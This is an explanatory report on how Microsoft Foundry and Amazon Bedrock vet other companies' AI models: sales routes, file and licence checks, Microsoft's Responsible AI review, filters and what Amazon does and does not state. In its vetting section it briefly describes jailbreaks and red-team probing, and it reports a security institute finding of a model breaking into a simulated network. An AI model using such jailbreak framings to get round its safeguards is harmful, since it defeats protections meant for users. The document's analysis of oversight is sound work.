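# How Microsoft and Amazon vet other companies' AI models before offering them on Azure AI Foundry and Amazon Bedrock

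## How the two clouds offer models made by others

Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock are cloud services through which businesses rent AI models. Foundry is part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, and Bedrock is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Both companies make some models of their own, but much of what they rent out comes from other developers, including Meta (which makes Llama), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Mistral AI in France and DeepSeek in China. Customers choose models from each service's catalog and deploy them (set them up for use). Microsoft and Amazon each decide which models to admit to their catalogs, and customers rely on the checks behind those decisions, often without knowing what those checks were.

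Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive and need specialists to maintain them. A business that rents a model doesn't have to buy this hardware, because the model runs on the cloud company's machines. The customer's software sends the model text through an API, a standard connection between programs, and gets text back. The bill usually depends on the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *Foundry Gets New Name, Anthropic Models* (DeMichillie, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Foundry at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The same API works with many models, so a customer can switch between them with little new code. AWS also promises in its *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* that it does not share inputs or outputs with the companies that made the models.

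The company or group that made a model is its provider. For many models, the provider also writes the licence and sets the price. Microsoft or Amazon, as the host, runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. According to Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions*, Microsoft does not share customers' prompts or the model's answers with the provider, though it may share a customer's contact details and volume of use.

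For every model in the catalog, Microsoft also makes customers responsible for obeying the law, choosing a model that suits the task, adding safeguards and reading the model card. A model card describes a model's purpose, limits, testing and known risks. The card for a translation model might include the languages it handles, its error rates and a warning against using it for medical leaflets. Microsoft also calls the catalog's page on each model a model card, and that page has a description, the licence and, for some models, benchmark scores.

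Much of the writing about Microsoft's catalog uses an older name. Microsoft launched the service as Azure AI Studio in November 2023, then renamed it Azure AI Foundry a year later and Microsoft Foundry in November 2025. DeMichillie thinks the latest name may signal a plan to expand beyond Azure. The new name entered Microsoft's contract terms on 1 January 2026, and schneider.im's *Microsoft Foundry*, a post on a licensing blog, describes the platform's functions as unchanged. Microsoft maintains a "classic" and a "new" version of the Foundry website, with documentation for each, and some of its documents still carry figures from before the catalog's largest expansion.

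### The routes into each catalog

Who is responsible for a model depends on how it is offered to customers. On Foundry, Microsoft sells Azure Direct models under its own terms and says it has evaluated them, whoever made them. Partner and community models come under their providers' terms, and Microsoft calls them Non-Microsoft Products in its documents. They make up the vast majority of the catalog, and their providers typically do the validation.

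Some partner and community models are serverless, meaning the host runs the model and the customer pays by the token without choosing a machine. Others run on what Microsoft calls managed compute, where the customer pays by the hour for dedicated machines. Managed compute mostly serves open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many come from Hugging Face, whose website is the main place developers publish such models.

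Amazon mainly offers other companies' models through Bedrock's own set of serverless models. Bedrock Marketplace adds a longer list, from which the customer can deploy a model after accepting the provider's licence and price. The customer also chooses the number and type of machines, according to AWS's *Deploy a model*. The model is hosted on SageMaker AI, Amazon's service for building and running machine-learning models. Customers can also register some models from JumpStart, SageMaker's own catalog, with Bedrock. With Custom Model Import, the customer supplies the model's files and Bedrock runs the model.

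| Route | Who runs the model | Whose terms apply | Who gives support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundry:** Azure Direct models | Microsoft | Microsoft's Product Terms, plus the model's licence | Microsoft |
| **Foundry:** partner and community models, serverless | Microsoft for most; unclear for Claude | The provider's | The provider; Microsoft for Claude |
| **Foundry:** managed compute, including the Hugging Face collection | Microsoft, on GPUs the customer rents by the hour; in the older version, virtual machines in the customer's Azure account | The model's licence | The provider, or Hugging Face for its collection |
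| **Bedrock:** serverless models | AWS | AWS's service terms, under which providers sell certain models as "Third-Party Content" | AWS, under the customer's support plan |
| **Bedrock Marketplace** | SageMaker AI, on machines the customer selects | The provider's licence and price | AWS, for the service |
| **Bedrock Custom Model Import** | AWS, from files the customer supplies | The licence under which the customer holds the model | AWS, for the service |
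| **SageMaker JumpStart** | SageMaker AI, on machines the customer selects | The model's licence | AWS, for the service |

Customers using the older version of managed compute needed a quota of virtual machines to hold the model's weights (its trained parameters). In June 2026, Microsoft introduced a replacement that removes the work of running virtual machines (*Announcing Foundry Managed Compute*, 2026), and it made the replacement generally available in November. Microsoft now provisions the GPUs and operates the software that serves the model (Bableshwar, *Serve open models in production with Foundry Managed Compute*, 2026). The customer still chooses the model and rents the capacity.

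Claude does not fit the table well. Microsoft classes it as a partner and community model, and Anthropic's terms govern data processing, but customers go to Microsoft for help. Microsoft does not state in its list of partner models whose machines run Claude. It acknowledges in a training course for beginners that vendors may host their own models, so the usual arrangement may not apply to Claude.

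A provider's name also doesn't determine which route its models take. Mistral has had models on all three Foundry routes: Microsoft has sold some directly, lists others as partner models, and names "some Mistral models" among those that need managed compute. In May 2025, Moneypenny (2025) announced in *Azure AI Foundry Models* that Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Mistral's programming model Codestral 2501 would join the direct family. A year later, Microsoft's list of partner and community models included both, along with Microsoft's own Phi models. The models may have moved, or the lists may overlap. Either way, a customer who wants to know whether Microsoft has evaluated a model has to look up that specific model.

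Leaving a model out of the catalog does not necessarily keep it off the cloud. AWS launched Custom Model Import in preview in April 2024 so that customers could bring models they had adapted to their own needs, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Amazon Bedrock offerings provide a new way to fast-track generative AI* (2024). The limit AWS describes in its FAQs is technical: the model must have a supported architecture, or internal design, such as Llama, Mistral or Flan. A customer can therefore run a modified Llama that Amazon never listed. Microsoft is adding a similar option. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, reported a limited preview in which customers deploy open-weight models to their own clusters of machines.

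### How many models each catalog holds

Microsoft advertises more than 11,000 models on its product page, but its documentation still gave a figure of more than 1,900 as of June 2026.

The most likely explanation is a single large addition. Moneypenny put the catalog at more than 1,800 models in 2024. On 19 May 2025, Hugging Face (2025) announced that over 10,000 of its models were now available on Azure AI Foundry, and Microsoft (2025) gave the same number. The Letter Two's *Microsoft Brings Grok 3, Local AI, and Multi-Agent Tools to Azure AI Foundry* (2025), which covered that day's announcements, still put the library at more than 1,900. Together these figures come to just under 12,000, so the smaller catalog figure almost certainly excludes the Hugging Face expansion and the larger one includes it. The documentation that gives the smaller figure also describes the Hugging Face collection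 as "hundreds" of models, which is consistent with this. Microsoft gives no breakdown beside either figure, so this remains an inference.

Sources also differ on how many models managed compute offers. In July 2026 Hugging Face (2026) described thousands of models as ready to deploy on the new version, but in November Bableshwar counted "150+". Neither explains the difference. Some of the thousands may run only on the older version, or Microsoft may have narrowed the list when the preview ended.

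The number of new models affects how closely each one can be vetted. Microsoft adds about 50 a month, according to its documentation, or two to three each working day, and the Hugging Face expansion added thousands at once. Software can scan files and read licences at that pace, but studying closely how each model behaves takes much more work.

Amazon's catalog is smaller. AWS's FAQs list twelve providers of Bedrock's serverless models, including Amazon, and mark a thirteenth, poolside, as coming soon. They don't give a total number of models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, the marketplace adds over 100 models. An older figure for JumpStart comes from AWS's *Use Amazon Bedrock tooling with Amazon SageMaker JumpStart models* (2024), which counted more than 400 models, over 100 of which customers could register with Bedrock. The same model may appear on more than one of these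 lists, so the figures can't be reliably added together.

### Four meanings of "vetting"

When a cloud company says it has vetted or screened a model, it may mean any of four checks, and a model that passes one can fail another.

A model arrives as a set of files, which can contain malicious code. Some file formats let a computer run instructions as it loads the model, so an attacker could hide a password-stealing program in what looks like a set of numbers. Checking for such code is like scanning an email attachment, and a clean result doesn't show how the model will answer questions.

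Learning that requires running the model and testing its outputs and actions. Ordinary tests put a fixed set of questions to the model and score the answers. In red teaming, the tester deliberately attacks a model or system to find harmful or insecure behaviour. A red teamer might ask a shop's chatbot for another customer's address in fifty different ways and record which attempts work. One kind of attack is the jailbreak, an input written to make a model ignore its safety training or instructions. A typical example is a request for bomb-making instructions presented as dialogue for a novel.

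Checking documents and licences is closer to legal work. It involves establishing whether the licence allows a cloud company to sell access to the model, whether there is a model card, and whether the card matches the files.

A cloud company can also vet a model's provider by checking who owns it, how seriously it takes safety, and whether it will fix reported faults. Microsoft says its partner and community models come from "trusted third-party organizations", among other sources. That implies some check of this kind, but Microsoft doesn't give its criteria there.

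Hugging Face has published an account of how models enter its Foundry collection. Staff at Hugging Face and Microsoft start by picking popular models. They review each licence against Microsoft's distribution policy and look for code that would run when the model loads, and they fix or exclude any model that would need to run outside code. Microsoft builds and scans the software that will serve the model, checks the weights against the published model card, and copies them into its own storage. Finally, the running model is tested for response format and speed. These checks of files and licences are fairly detailed, but none of the published steps tests for harmful answers, so Hugging Face's description of the models as "security-screened" is not evidence that they behave safely.

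Other protections work after a model is listed. A content filter is separate software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. If a user asks for methods of self-harm, the filter can block the message before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the user. Microsoft switches on such a filter by default for serverless language models, and customers can switch it off. During the public preview of the new managed compute, Microsoft included no built-in filter and left customers to connect one themselves. AWS offers Bedrock Guardrails, which customers configure for their own applications.

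Both hosts also supply tools for testing models. Foundry includes an AI Red Teaming Agent, and Bedrock customers can score models for accuracy, robustness and toxicity. Customers run these tests for their own purposes, and the tools' availability does not mean that Microsoft or Amazon ran them on a given model before listing it.

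## Microsoft's review and which models it covers

Microsoft's clearest statement about which catalog models it has evaluated is in the April 2026 version of a transparency note on the tools Foundry customers can use to test their own applications. Microsoft publishes these notes to explain how its AI products work and where they fall short. In this one, it says it has evaluated the models "sold directly by Azure" under its Responsible AI standards. It says all other models "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and lists among them Anthropic's models, the open models from Hugging Face, and those from Fireworks AI, a company that runs open-weight models for other businesses.

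Microsoft staff check the licences and files of the Hugging Face models, so by saying that it hasn't "evaluated" them, the company most likely means that they didn't go through the review that its responsible AI rules require. This statement is blunter than the one on the catalog's overview page, where Microsoft says that providers "typically" validate partner and community models themselves. A customer who read only that page could reasonably assume that Microsoft did some safety testing too.

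Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whichever kind of model they choose. Its tool for this uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to attack the customer's application and a second GPT-4o to grade the answers for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, successful jailbreaks and copying of protected text. Microsoft recommends the tool for English only and warns that it can't replace manual red teaming. The list of risks doesn't include help with hacking, so a bank that ran the tool on a chatbot built with Claude might not learn whether the chatbot would help users break into a network.

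### Why the sales route decides

Microsoft doesn't explain why it treats Azure Direct and partner models differently, but its contracts suggest a reason. It sells Azure Direct models under its own terms and guarantees a level of service, so customers will hold Microsoft responsible when one goes wrong. It vouches much less for partner models, which customers mostly buy through Azure Marketplace, its online shop for other companies' products.

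Whether Microsoft evaluates a model depends on whether it sells the model directly, not on what the model can do. Microsoft's model-specific terms of June 2026 list the models of Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, among those it sells directly, so the evaluation covers them. It does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Microsoft listed among its partner and community models in May 2026. Anthropic alone decides who may use that model and gives priority to defensive cybersecurity. Microsoft refers customers who want guidance on using it responsibly to Anthropic's system card, a long report on how Anthropic tested the model.

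Some providers also have models in both categories. Microsoft sells some Llama models directly and has others on its partner list, along with some of its own Phi models. If the transparency note's "all other models" includes everything on the partner list, Microsoft is saying it has not evaluated Phi, even though its own red team has tested it. The statement is therefore reliable for Claude and the Hugging Face collection, which Microsoft names, but less certain for the rest of the list.

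Microsoft also uses the term Non-Microsoft Product inconsistently. In the transparency note, it uses the term for models that it doesn't sell directly. On the catalog's overview page, it uses the term for all models "from providers other than Microsoft", which would include xAI's Grok and every other Azure Direct model from outside Microsoft. Customers therefore can't tell from the label whether Microsoft has reviewed a model.

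Customers may also be unable to tell the two kinds of model apart by browsing the catalog. According to a reply about unexpected bills on Microsoft's support forum, the catalog shows both kinds side by side, with no badge to mark the ones sold through the Marketplace. The reply recommends filtering by the "Direct from Azure" collection, which shows the models that Microsoft itself bills for. A customer who wants an evaluated model could use the same filter.

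Customers still have work to do after choosing an evaluated model. Under the June 2026 terms, anyone using a Black Forest Labs model must either filter its output for unlawful or infringing content or review that output before distributing it. Customers using Mistral models sold directly by Microsoft may not bypass the models' moderation or carry out "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". Red teaming often involves such testing. Microsoft may not intend the clause to stop ordinary safety tests, but a cautious company lawyer could read it as conflicting with the advice to evaluate every model.

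### What the review involves

Microsoft bases the review on its Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy that dates from 2019. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of how the company applies the standard. It covers AI releases across the whole company and doesn't describe a separate procedure for catalog models. Azure Direct models presumably go through some version of the general process, though Microsoft doesn't say which parts apply to a model that another company has already trained and tested.

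Microsoft begins by classifying the risk of a planned release. Employees answer a few factual questions about it, and software assigns the matching requirements. Microsoft also requires a Sensitive Uses review when foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that decides which patients get treatment first would need this review. These criteria are easier to apply to a finished application than to a general-purpose model, which customers could use in any of these ways.

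The next three steps are map, measure and manage, names taken from a risk management framework by NIST, the US standards institute. To map the risks, the team identifies which of the dozens of risks in Microsoft's central catalog apply to the product. For agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), this includes working out how an attacker might misuse the agent's tools, permissions or memory.

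At the measuring stage, the product team does the basic tests for those risks. Microsoft's central teams play a larger part when the technology is likely to have a high impact, as with "more capable general-purpose models". A model's capability therefore affects how closely Microsoft examines it, although the sales route determines whether a catalog model enters the process at all.

The central teams use an internal platform to run standard benchmarks on subjects such as biology research, hazardous content and the fair representation of people. They also have software that turns a written definition of a risk into test questions and scores the answers. Separately, the AI Red Team attacks selected products by hand and with automated tools. Microsoft also hires outside testers. Over the year, it worked with ten firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe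 risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

Microsoft's researchers have concluded that this kind of testing can give unreliable results. They found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in tests where one AI system grades another. The tool Microsoft offers customers for testing their own applications relies on one AI system grading another.

To manage the risks, the team adds safeguards, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do, and writes documentation for users. Assessment teams review the test results and safeguards before release. Microsoft often releases models in stages. For example, it gave its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to selected customers in a private preview before opening a public preview in August 2026. For the most advanced models, a further policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, adds requirements on dangerous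 capabilities.

The report's most detailed example covers MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, two image generators that Microsoft built. Staff first tested MAI-Image-1 without filters and found that jailbreaks could make it produce some harmful images. They then turned on filters for prompts and images, retested the model with an internal set of hostile prompts, and added detectors for harmful content the filters had missed. After testing it on a public benchmark, they turned to child safety. A harmless prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even though it didn't mention them, so the team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some innocent images.

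For the second model, staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images. They found very few that might be harmful and described those as ambiguous. One showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The model then went through a central evaluation before its public preview on Foundry, and Microsoft added more safeguards as a result.

This review was serious and led to changes, but it covered Microsoft's own product. Microsoft had filtered the training data to remove violent and abusive material, which it can't do for a finished model from Meta or xAI. The report's other two examples, MAI-Thinking-1 and the computer-use model Fara-7B, are also Microsoft models. Microsoft describes no review of another company's catalog model in comparable detail. Even for its own image generators, it describes the number of failures as "limited" or "very small" and gives no rates, so outsiders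 can't compare the results with those of other models.

### What the 2026 rewrite requires for other companies' models

Microsoft rewrote the Standard in the year before the 2026 report, with contributions from more than 80 employees, and divided it into two chapters. The Developer Chapter sets requirements for Microsoft's own ("first-party") models, platform services and applications. The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft deploys other companies' AI applications, either for its employees or for the public on its websites and products.

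Neither description clearly fits a model such as Llama or Grok in the Foundry catalog. Microsoft didn't develop the model, and customers use it as a component to build their own products, so it isn't a finished application like a recruitment assistant that Microsoft buys for its HR department. The report contains no requirement specific to third-party models sold through the catalog. Microsoft may treat an Azure Direct model as first-party technology because it sells the model under its own terms, or it may have a rule that it left out of the report.

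The Deployer Chapter shows what such a requirement might look like. Before Microsoft deploys another company's application, staff must read the developer's documentation on intended uses, limits and possible misuse, and check whether the planned use is sensitive or forbidden. They assess the risks of Microsoft's particular use and add safeguards where needed. They also record the remaining risks and their reasons for going ahead, and write a plan for handling incidents. A host could do most of this for a model in its catalog, but it would have to consider thousands of possible uses.

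In the report, Microsoft discusses Foundry mainly as a set of tools customers can use to test agents, trace what they did and restrict what they can reach. Microsoft also says Foundry is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors for that standard examine a company's management system, so the certificate doesn't show that any given model in the catalog is safe.

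Microsoft also reviews its own applications, which may contain other companies' models, so its reviewers could still examine a model that Microsoft hasn't evaluated for the catalog. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, needed a Sensitive Uses review, and its developers tested it for jailbreaks and for malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Such tests cover the model together with Microsoft's permissions and filters, so a Foundry customer who uses the same model without them can't assume the same results.

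### What the review counts cover

Microsoft publishes several figures for its testing and reviews, which measure different things over different periods.

| Figure | Period | What Microsoft counted | What it says about coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 2024 | AI Red Team operations | Every flagship Azure OpenAI model and every Phi model |
| More than 100 | 2025 | AI Red Team operations | New, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios |
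| Nearly 2,500 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Generative AI reviews | 30% involved agents |
| More than 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Sensitive Uses reviews | Nearly 30% were custom work for customers |

None of the totals separates out third-party models. The 2024 figure comes closest, because Microsoft says its red team covered all the flagship Azure OpenAI models, which OpenAI developed. Microsoft made no such statement about Llama, Mistral or any other outside models. In its 2026 report, Microsoft gives a higher total for 2025 but doesn't repeat the claim of full coverage, even for OpenAI's models.

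The count of nearly 2,500 is harder to interpret because Microsoft variously describes it as "generative AI releases" that it assessed, product and feature reviews, and cases that employees submitted "to receive guidance". Assessing a release sounds like deciding whether it can go ahead, but giving guidance could mean answering a question. The count works out to about ten per working day, so many of the reviews must have been fairly routine, which would fit with the automatic sorting at the start of the process. Microsoft doesn't say how many ended in a refusal.

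Microsoft adds roughly 50 models a month to the catalog, or about 600 a year. If the red team had spent each of its 100 or so operations on a different new catalog model, it would have covered about one in six of a year's additions. The actual share must be lower, because the team also tests Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot.

### From "adherence" to "internal review"

Microsoft's description of the Azure Direct models became more cautious after July 2025. That month, *Explore Azure AI Foundry Models* said these models had "undergone rigorous evaluation" and listed "Adherence to Microsoft's Responsible AI standards" among their characteristics. By April 2026, the overview page said that Microsoft "has evaluated these models" and that they were "Subject to internal review based on Microsoft's Responsible AI standards".

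In the older wording, Microsoft said that models adhere to a standard, so a customer who found that one didn't could fairly say that Microsoft had misdescribed it. In the newer wording, Microsoft commits only to a review procedure. It could find serious faults in a model, add a filter and sell it, and the description would still be accurate. The April 2026 page also omits an earlier claim of "extensive performance benchmarking and validation", and it includes a list of customers' responsibilities that wasn't there in July 2025.

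However, Microsoft also added that customers can find the risks, mitigations and limitations of Azure Direct models in model documentation and transparency reports. This promise is more useful than "rigorous" because customers can check whether the documents exist and what they contain.

Microsoft didn't make this change everywhere, so it shouldn't be read as a formal retreat. In June 2026, a related Microsoft page still used the words "rigorous evaluation" and "adherence" to describe the same models. The company may have softened one page on legal advice and missed the other, or different teams may maintain them. For at least part of 2026, customers could read different promises about the same models, depending on which page they opened.

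### Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra as test cases

Claude is a prominent model in the catalog, but Microsoft's transparency note names Anthropic's models first among those the company has not evaluated. In a blog post announcing Claude on Foundry, Microsoft promoted the platform as combining advanced models with "Responsible AI all within a unified environment". Its May 2026 list of partner models also says that Claude performs well "while maintaining high safety standards".

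These statements don't strictly contradict each other. "Responsible AI" in the blog post can refer to Foundry's filters and testing tools, which customers can use with many models, and the praise for Claude's safety may rest on Anthropic's own extensive testing. But a customer would probably take the marketing to mean that Microsoft had done its own check of Claude. Microsoft says it hadn't, so the customer is relying on Anthropic for the safety of the model itself.

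By its own rule, Microsoft should have evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which became generally available on Foundry on 17 November 2026, because it includes Azure OpenAI in the family of models it sells directly. There was good reason to look closely, since OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. Two weeks after the Foundry launch, the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The institute said this supported the rating.

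In the launch post, Microsoft reported that its own test found GPT-6.2 Astra more accurate on average than GPT-6 Astra while producing far fewer tokens, which lowers the cost of each task. Microsoft recommended the model for "complex reasoning and high-stakes decisions" and advised customers to run evaluations to choose between models. The post covered the model's abilities, deployment options and prices, but Microsoft didn't mention the Critical rating or any safety review of its own. It also didn't say in the post whether its red team had tested the model's hacking ability or it had relied on OpenAI's results.

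## What Amazon says it checks for Bedrock

In its general documents about Bedrock, Amazon describes no safety test that another company's model must pass before it is listed. Amazon mentions none in the AI section of its service terms, its customer agreement, its Responsible AI Policy, or the FAQ answers on security, model evaluation and filtering. The user guide's pages on model access, data retention and abuse detection don't mention one either, nor do Amazon's blog posts on safety and refused requests. Amazon may test models privately or describe its tests elsewhere, such as in a particular model's launch post. Microsoft tells customers which models it hasn't evaluated, but Amazon's general documents give Bedrock customers no such information.

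### Claims about safety, choice and privacy

AWS's blog post *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* describes Bedrock's models as "inherently designed with safety mechanisms to prevent harmful outputs", which is the closest Amazon comes to a safety claim about other companies' models. The providers designed those mechanisms. According to AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, each provider trains its own models to refuse certain requests, and the refusals vary between models and even between versions of the same model. AWS doesn't mention a minimum that they must all meet, so customers can learn little about any particular model from its claim.

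Amazon gives far more detail about testing its own models than about testing other companies' models. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amazon's statement for that year's UK summit, says the company tested its Titan models during development, before release and afterwards, and lists paying outsiders to try to jailbreak them as one option. Bedrock already offered Claude and Llama 2, but Amazon's answer on model testing covers only Titan. The question was about each company's own models, so the omission is weak evidence of what Amazon did with the others.

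Amazon later had the testing firm Alice manually red-team its Nova Premier model before release. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and AI Service Cards also cover its own models.

The AWS Responsible AI Policy sets rules for customers, including those who use third-party models (AWS, 2025), whereas Microsoft wrote its Responsible AI Standard for its own staff. AWS customers may not use AI for deliberate disinformation or unlawful tracking, for example. If they use it for decisions about jobs, loans or medical treatment, they must assess the risks and add human oversight and testing. The policy does not require Amazon to test a model before listing it.

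Amazon promotes its selection of models mostly on performance and choice. In its FAQs, AWS gives five reasons to use Bedrock: the range of leading models, customisation, agents, connections to a company's own data, and security. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted Vasi Philomin, then AWS's vice president of generative AI, who attributed Bedrock's popularity to "the broadest selection of leading foundation models". Words like "leading" suggest that Amazon picks models on some measure of quality, but it doesn't name the measure or a pass mark. The FAQs include one verified result for an outside model, and it concerns speed. Anthropic confirmed that Claude 3.5 Haiku ran faster on AWS than anywhere else.

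Amazon's most specific promises are about security and privacy. AWS encrypts customers' data, doesn't use it to train models, and is certified to standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security. Like Microsoft's ISO 42001 certificate, the ISO 27001 certificate doesn't show that any given model is safe.

### How a provider's model gets onto Bedrock

Amazon keeps each provider's models in a separate AWS account, called a model deployment account. Providers can't access these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Requests to the models stay inside AWS's network.

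An older passage from the user guide, quoted on AWS's support forum in *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, calls these "escrow" accounts and explains how they work. The provider uploads its model to one, and a separate Bedrock account has permission to call the model when a customer sends a request. The escrow account has no permission to access Bedrock's accounts, and the provider can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. Poolside, which makes programming models, says AWS encrypts the stored models.

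Suppose a hospital uses Claude on Bedrock to summarise patients' notes. The notes go to a copy of Claude inside AWS, and Anthropic sees neither the notes nor the summary. But the summary could still leave out an allergy or invent a diagnosis, because the separate account controls who can read the notes and doesn't change the model. AWS makes a similar point about data when it answers customers' concerns about DeepSeek, saying that the model runs independently of DeepSeek's own data collection. That addresses the fear of data going to China, but not doubts about the model's answers.

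Amazon doesn't say what happens between the upload and the listing. It could test a model's behaviour at that stage, even when the provider keeps the weights secret, because Amazon runs the model and can send it questions.

AWS has also made an exception to its privacy promise. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* says customers' inputs and outputs are "never shared with model providers", but in June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to let AWS share their prompts and the models' answers with Anthropic. By October, AWS had dropped this requirement and said it didn't share content with any provider on Bedrock. Claude Platform on AWS is a separate product. Under the May 2026 service terms, AWS passes content from customers who use it to Anthropic, which processes the content outside AWS.

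### Who sells the model and who answers for it

Microsoft says it evaluates the models it sells directly on Foundry. Amazon also sells some outside models itself, but doesn't say the same about them. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists AWS as the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemma, while Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 Labs and Luma AI sell their own. AWS classes all of these models as "Third-Party Content", including the ones it sells, and refers Qwen and DeepSeek customers to the maker's Hugging Face page for additional terms. That clause was still in the service terms in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*.

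AWS (2026) lets customers use third-party content "at your election" under its customer agreement and gives no warranty that the content is free of harmful components. AWS also offers its own services "as is", so the disclaimer is ordinary legal caution and doesn't show that Amazon skipped any checks.

AWS distinguishes more clearly between its own models and other companies' in its promise to defend customers against copyright claims. The promise covers output from a list of AWS's own models and applications. The list includes no third-party models, so AWS doesn't offer this protection to customers who buy Qwen from it. Anthropic and Cohere make similar promises for the models they sell on Bedrock.

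Anthropic and Cohere leave it to customers to judge whether a model's answers suit their purpose. AWS gives the same advice and supplies tools for comparing models. But some of the companies' terms could restrict this testing. Cohere forbids customers to use its models "for the purpose of benchmarking or conducting competitive analysis" of its products. Cohere may have meant this rule for rivals, but a customer who scored its model against Claude could break it while following AWS's advice. AWS also suggests red teaming, yet its Responsible AI Policy bans deliberately getting around safety filters and states no exception for testers.

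### What Amazon says about each route

In its general documents, Amazon says little about its checks on any of the four routes to a model.

| Route | Who chooses the model | What Amazon says about checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Serverless models** | Amazon, from "leading AI companies" | No safety test or selection criteria in the FAQs or service terms |
| **Bedrock Marketplace** | Amazon offers "popular, emerging, or specialized" models; the provider sets the licence and price | No safety test in the FAQs |
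| **SageMaker JumpStart** | Amazon maintains the catalog | Bedrock's FAQs and service terms don't cover it |
| **Custom Model Import** | The customer, who supplies the weights | The model must have a supported architecture; "automated validation" at launch |

The "automated validation" comes from Constellation Research's *Amazon Bedrock gets custom model import, evaluation tools, new Titan models*, which doesn't explain what the software validates. It might check the format of the files or scan them for malicious code. The architecture requirement wouldn't keep out a harmful model, because a Llama model retrained to answer every harmful request would still have the Llama architecture.

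Safeguards can also differ by route. Customers can connect a Marketplace model directly to Guardrails, Amazon's content filter, only if the model works with Bedrock's standard conversation interface. Otherwise, they can send the text to the filter separately, which takes extra programming.

### Access by default

Until about October 2025, customers had to switch on each Bedrock model before using it. AWS then removed this step and made serverless models available automatically, as AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains. When a customer first uses a third-party model, Bedrock sets up any required subscription in the background. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, that first use also counts as accepting the provider's licence.

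There are some exceptions. Anthropic requires new customers to fill in a form with their company's name, website, industry and intended use. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, without waiting for a review. Customers who reach Claude through one of Bedrock's newer technical entry points don't need the form. In GovCloud, AWS's service for US government work, customers still enable models by hand. Accounts also need a valid payment method and, for models sold through AWS Marketplace, the right permissions.

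A company that wants to read a model's licence or test the model before allowing its use must do the blocking itself. AWS explains how, using a block on all DeepSeek models as one example. It warns that a list of banned models needs constant upkeep, because each new model is available until someone adds it to the list. AWS prefers a rule that blocks every model by default, so new ones stay blocked until the company's own staff approve them.

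### What Amazon relies on after listing

Customers can set up Guardrails to block content such as hate, violence, personal details and attempted jailbreaks. They have to create a guardrail themselves, whereas Foundry applies its filter by default. A company can then require the guardrail for all its accounts.

AWS says Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content, so by that figure at least 12% gets through. AWS also warns that the filter is ineffective in languages it doesn't support, and the basic tier supports only three.

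Bedrock also has automated abuse detection, which customers don't need to set up. AWS says only that it "may" use this to look for breaches of its own rules or a provider's. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may then ask the customer to explain, and may suspend access if the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply. AWS may also block images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities.

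This software looks for customers who misuse a model, so it probably wouldn't detect that a model had given the wrong dose to a nurse who was using it properly. AWS also relies on customers to investigate abuse reports. It asks them to acknowledge a report within 24 hours and gives them a small sample of prompt IDs to look up. But Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a customer who never turned it on may have no record of those prompts.

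The providers' use policies add further rules for customers, which may restrict surveillance or predictive policing, for example. Some providers grant exceptions. Like AWS's own policy, these rules govern how people use a model and don't involve testing it.

AWS watches some of the most capable models more closely. It says in the October 2026 documentation for its European cloud that it keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that its staff may read messages that software flags. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's models, apart from four open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It doesn't pass any of this to the models' providers.

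Model providers, not Amazon, decide which models get human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some providers require it as a condition of access, and AWS reviews content only for those providers' models. Suspected child abuse material is a separate case. DeepSeek's models aren't among those that require review, so AWS staff don't routinely read flagged DeepSeek traffic, regardless of how easy the model is to jailbreak.

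### Whether later controls can replace earlier tests

AWS has a reasonable case for giving customers much of the responsibility. The same request can be harmful from one user and legitimate from another. A police analyst, for example, may need a model to read violent threats, and a health worker may need it to summarise notes about suicide. Amazon can't know every use in advance. AWS argues that published benchmarks can help customers narrow their choice of models, but that customers can only find out whether a model works for them by testing it on their own data.

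AWS's *Layer 2*, guidance on building an approved set of models, suggests ways to score them, including ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. ROUGE-L helps a company compare summaries, but it wouldn't reveal whether a model gives bomb-making instructions. Companies would need separate safety tests, and small ones may not have anyone who can run them.

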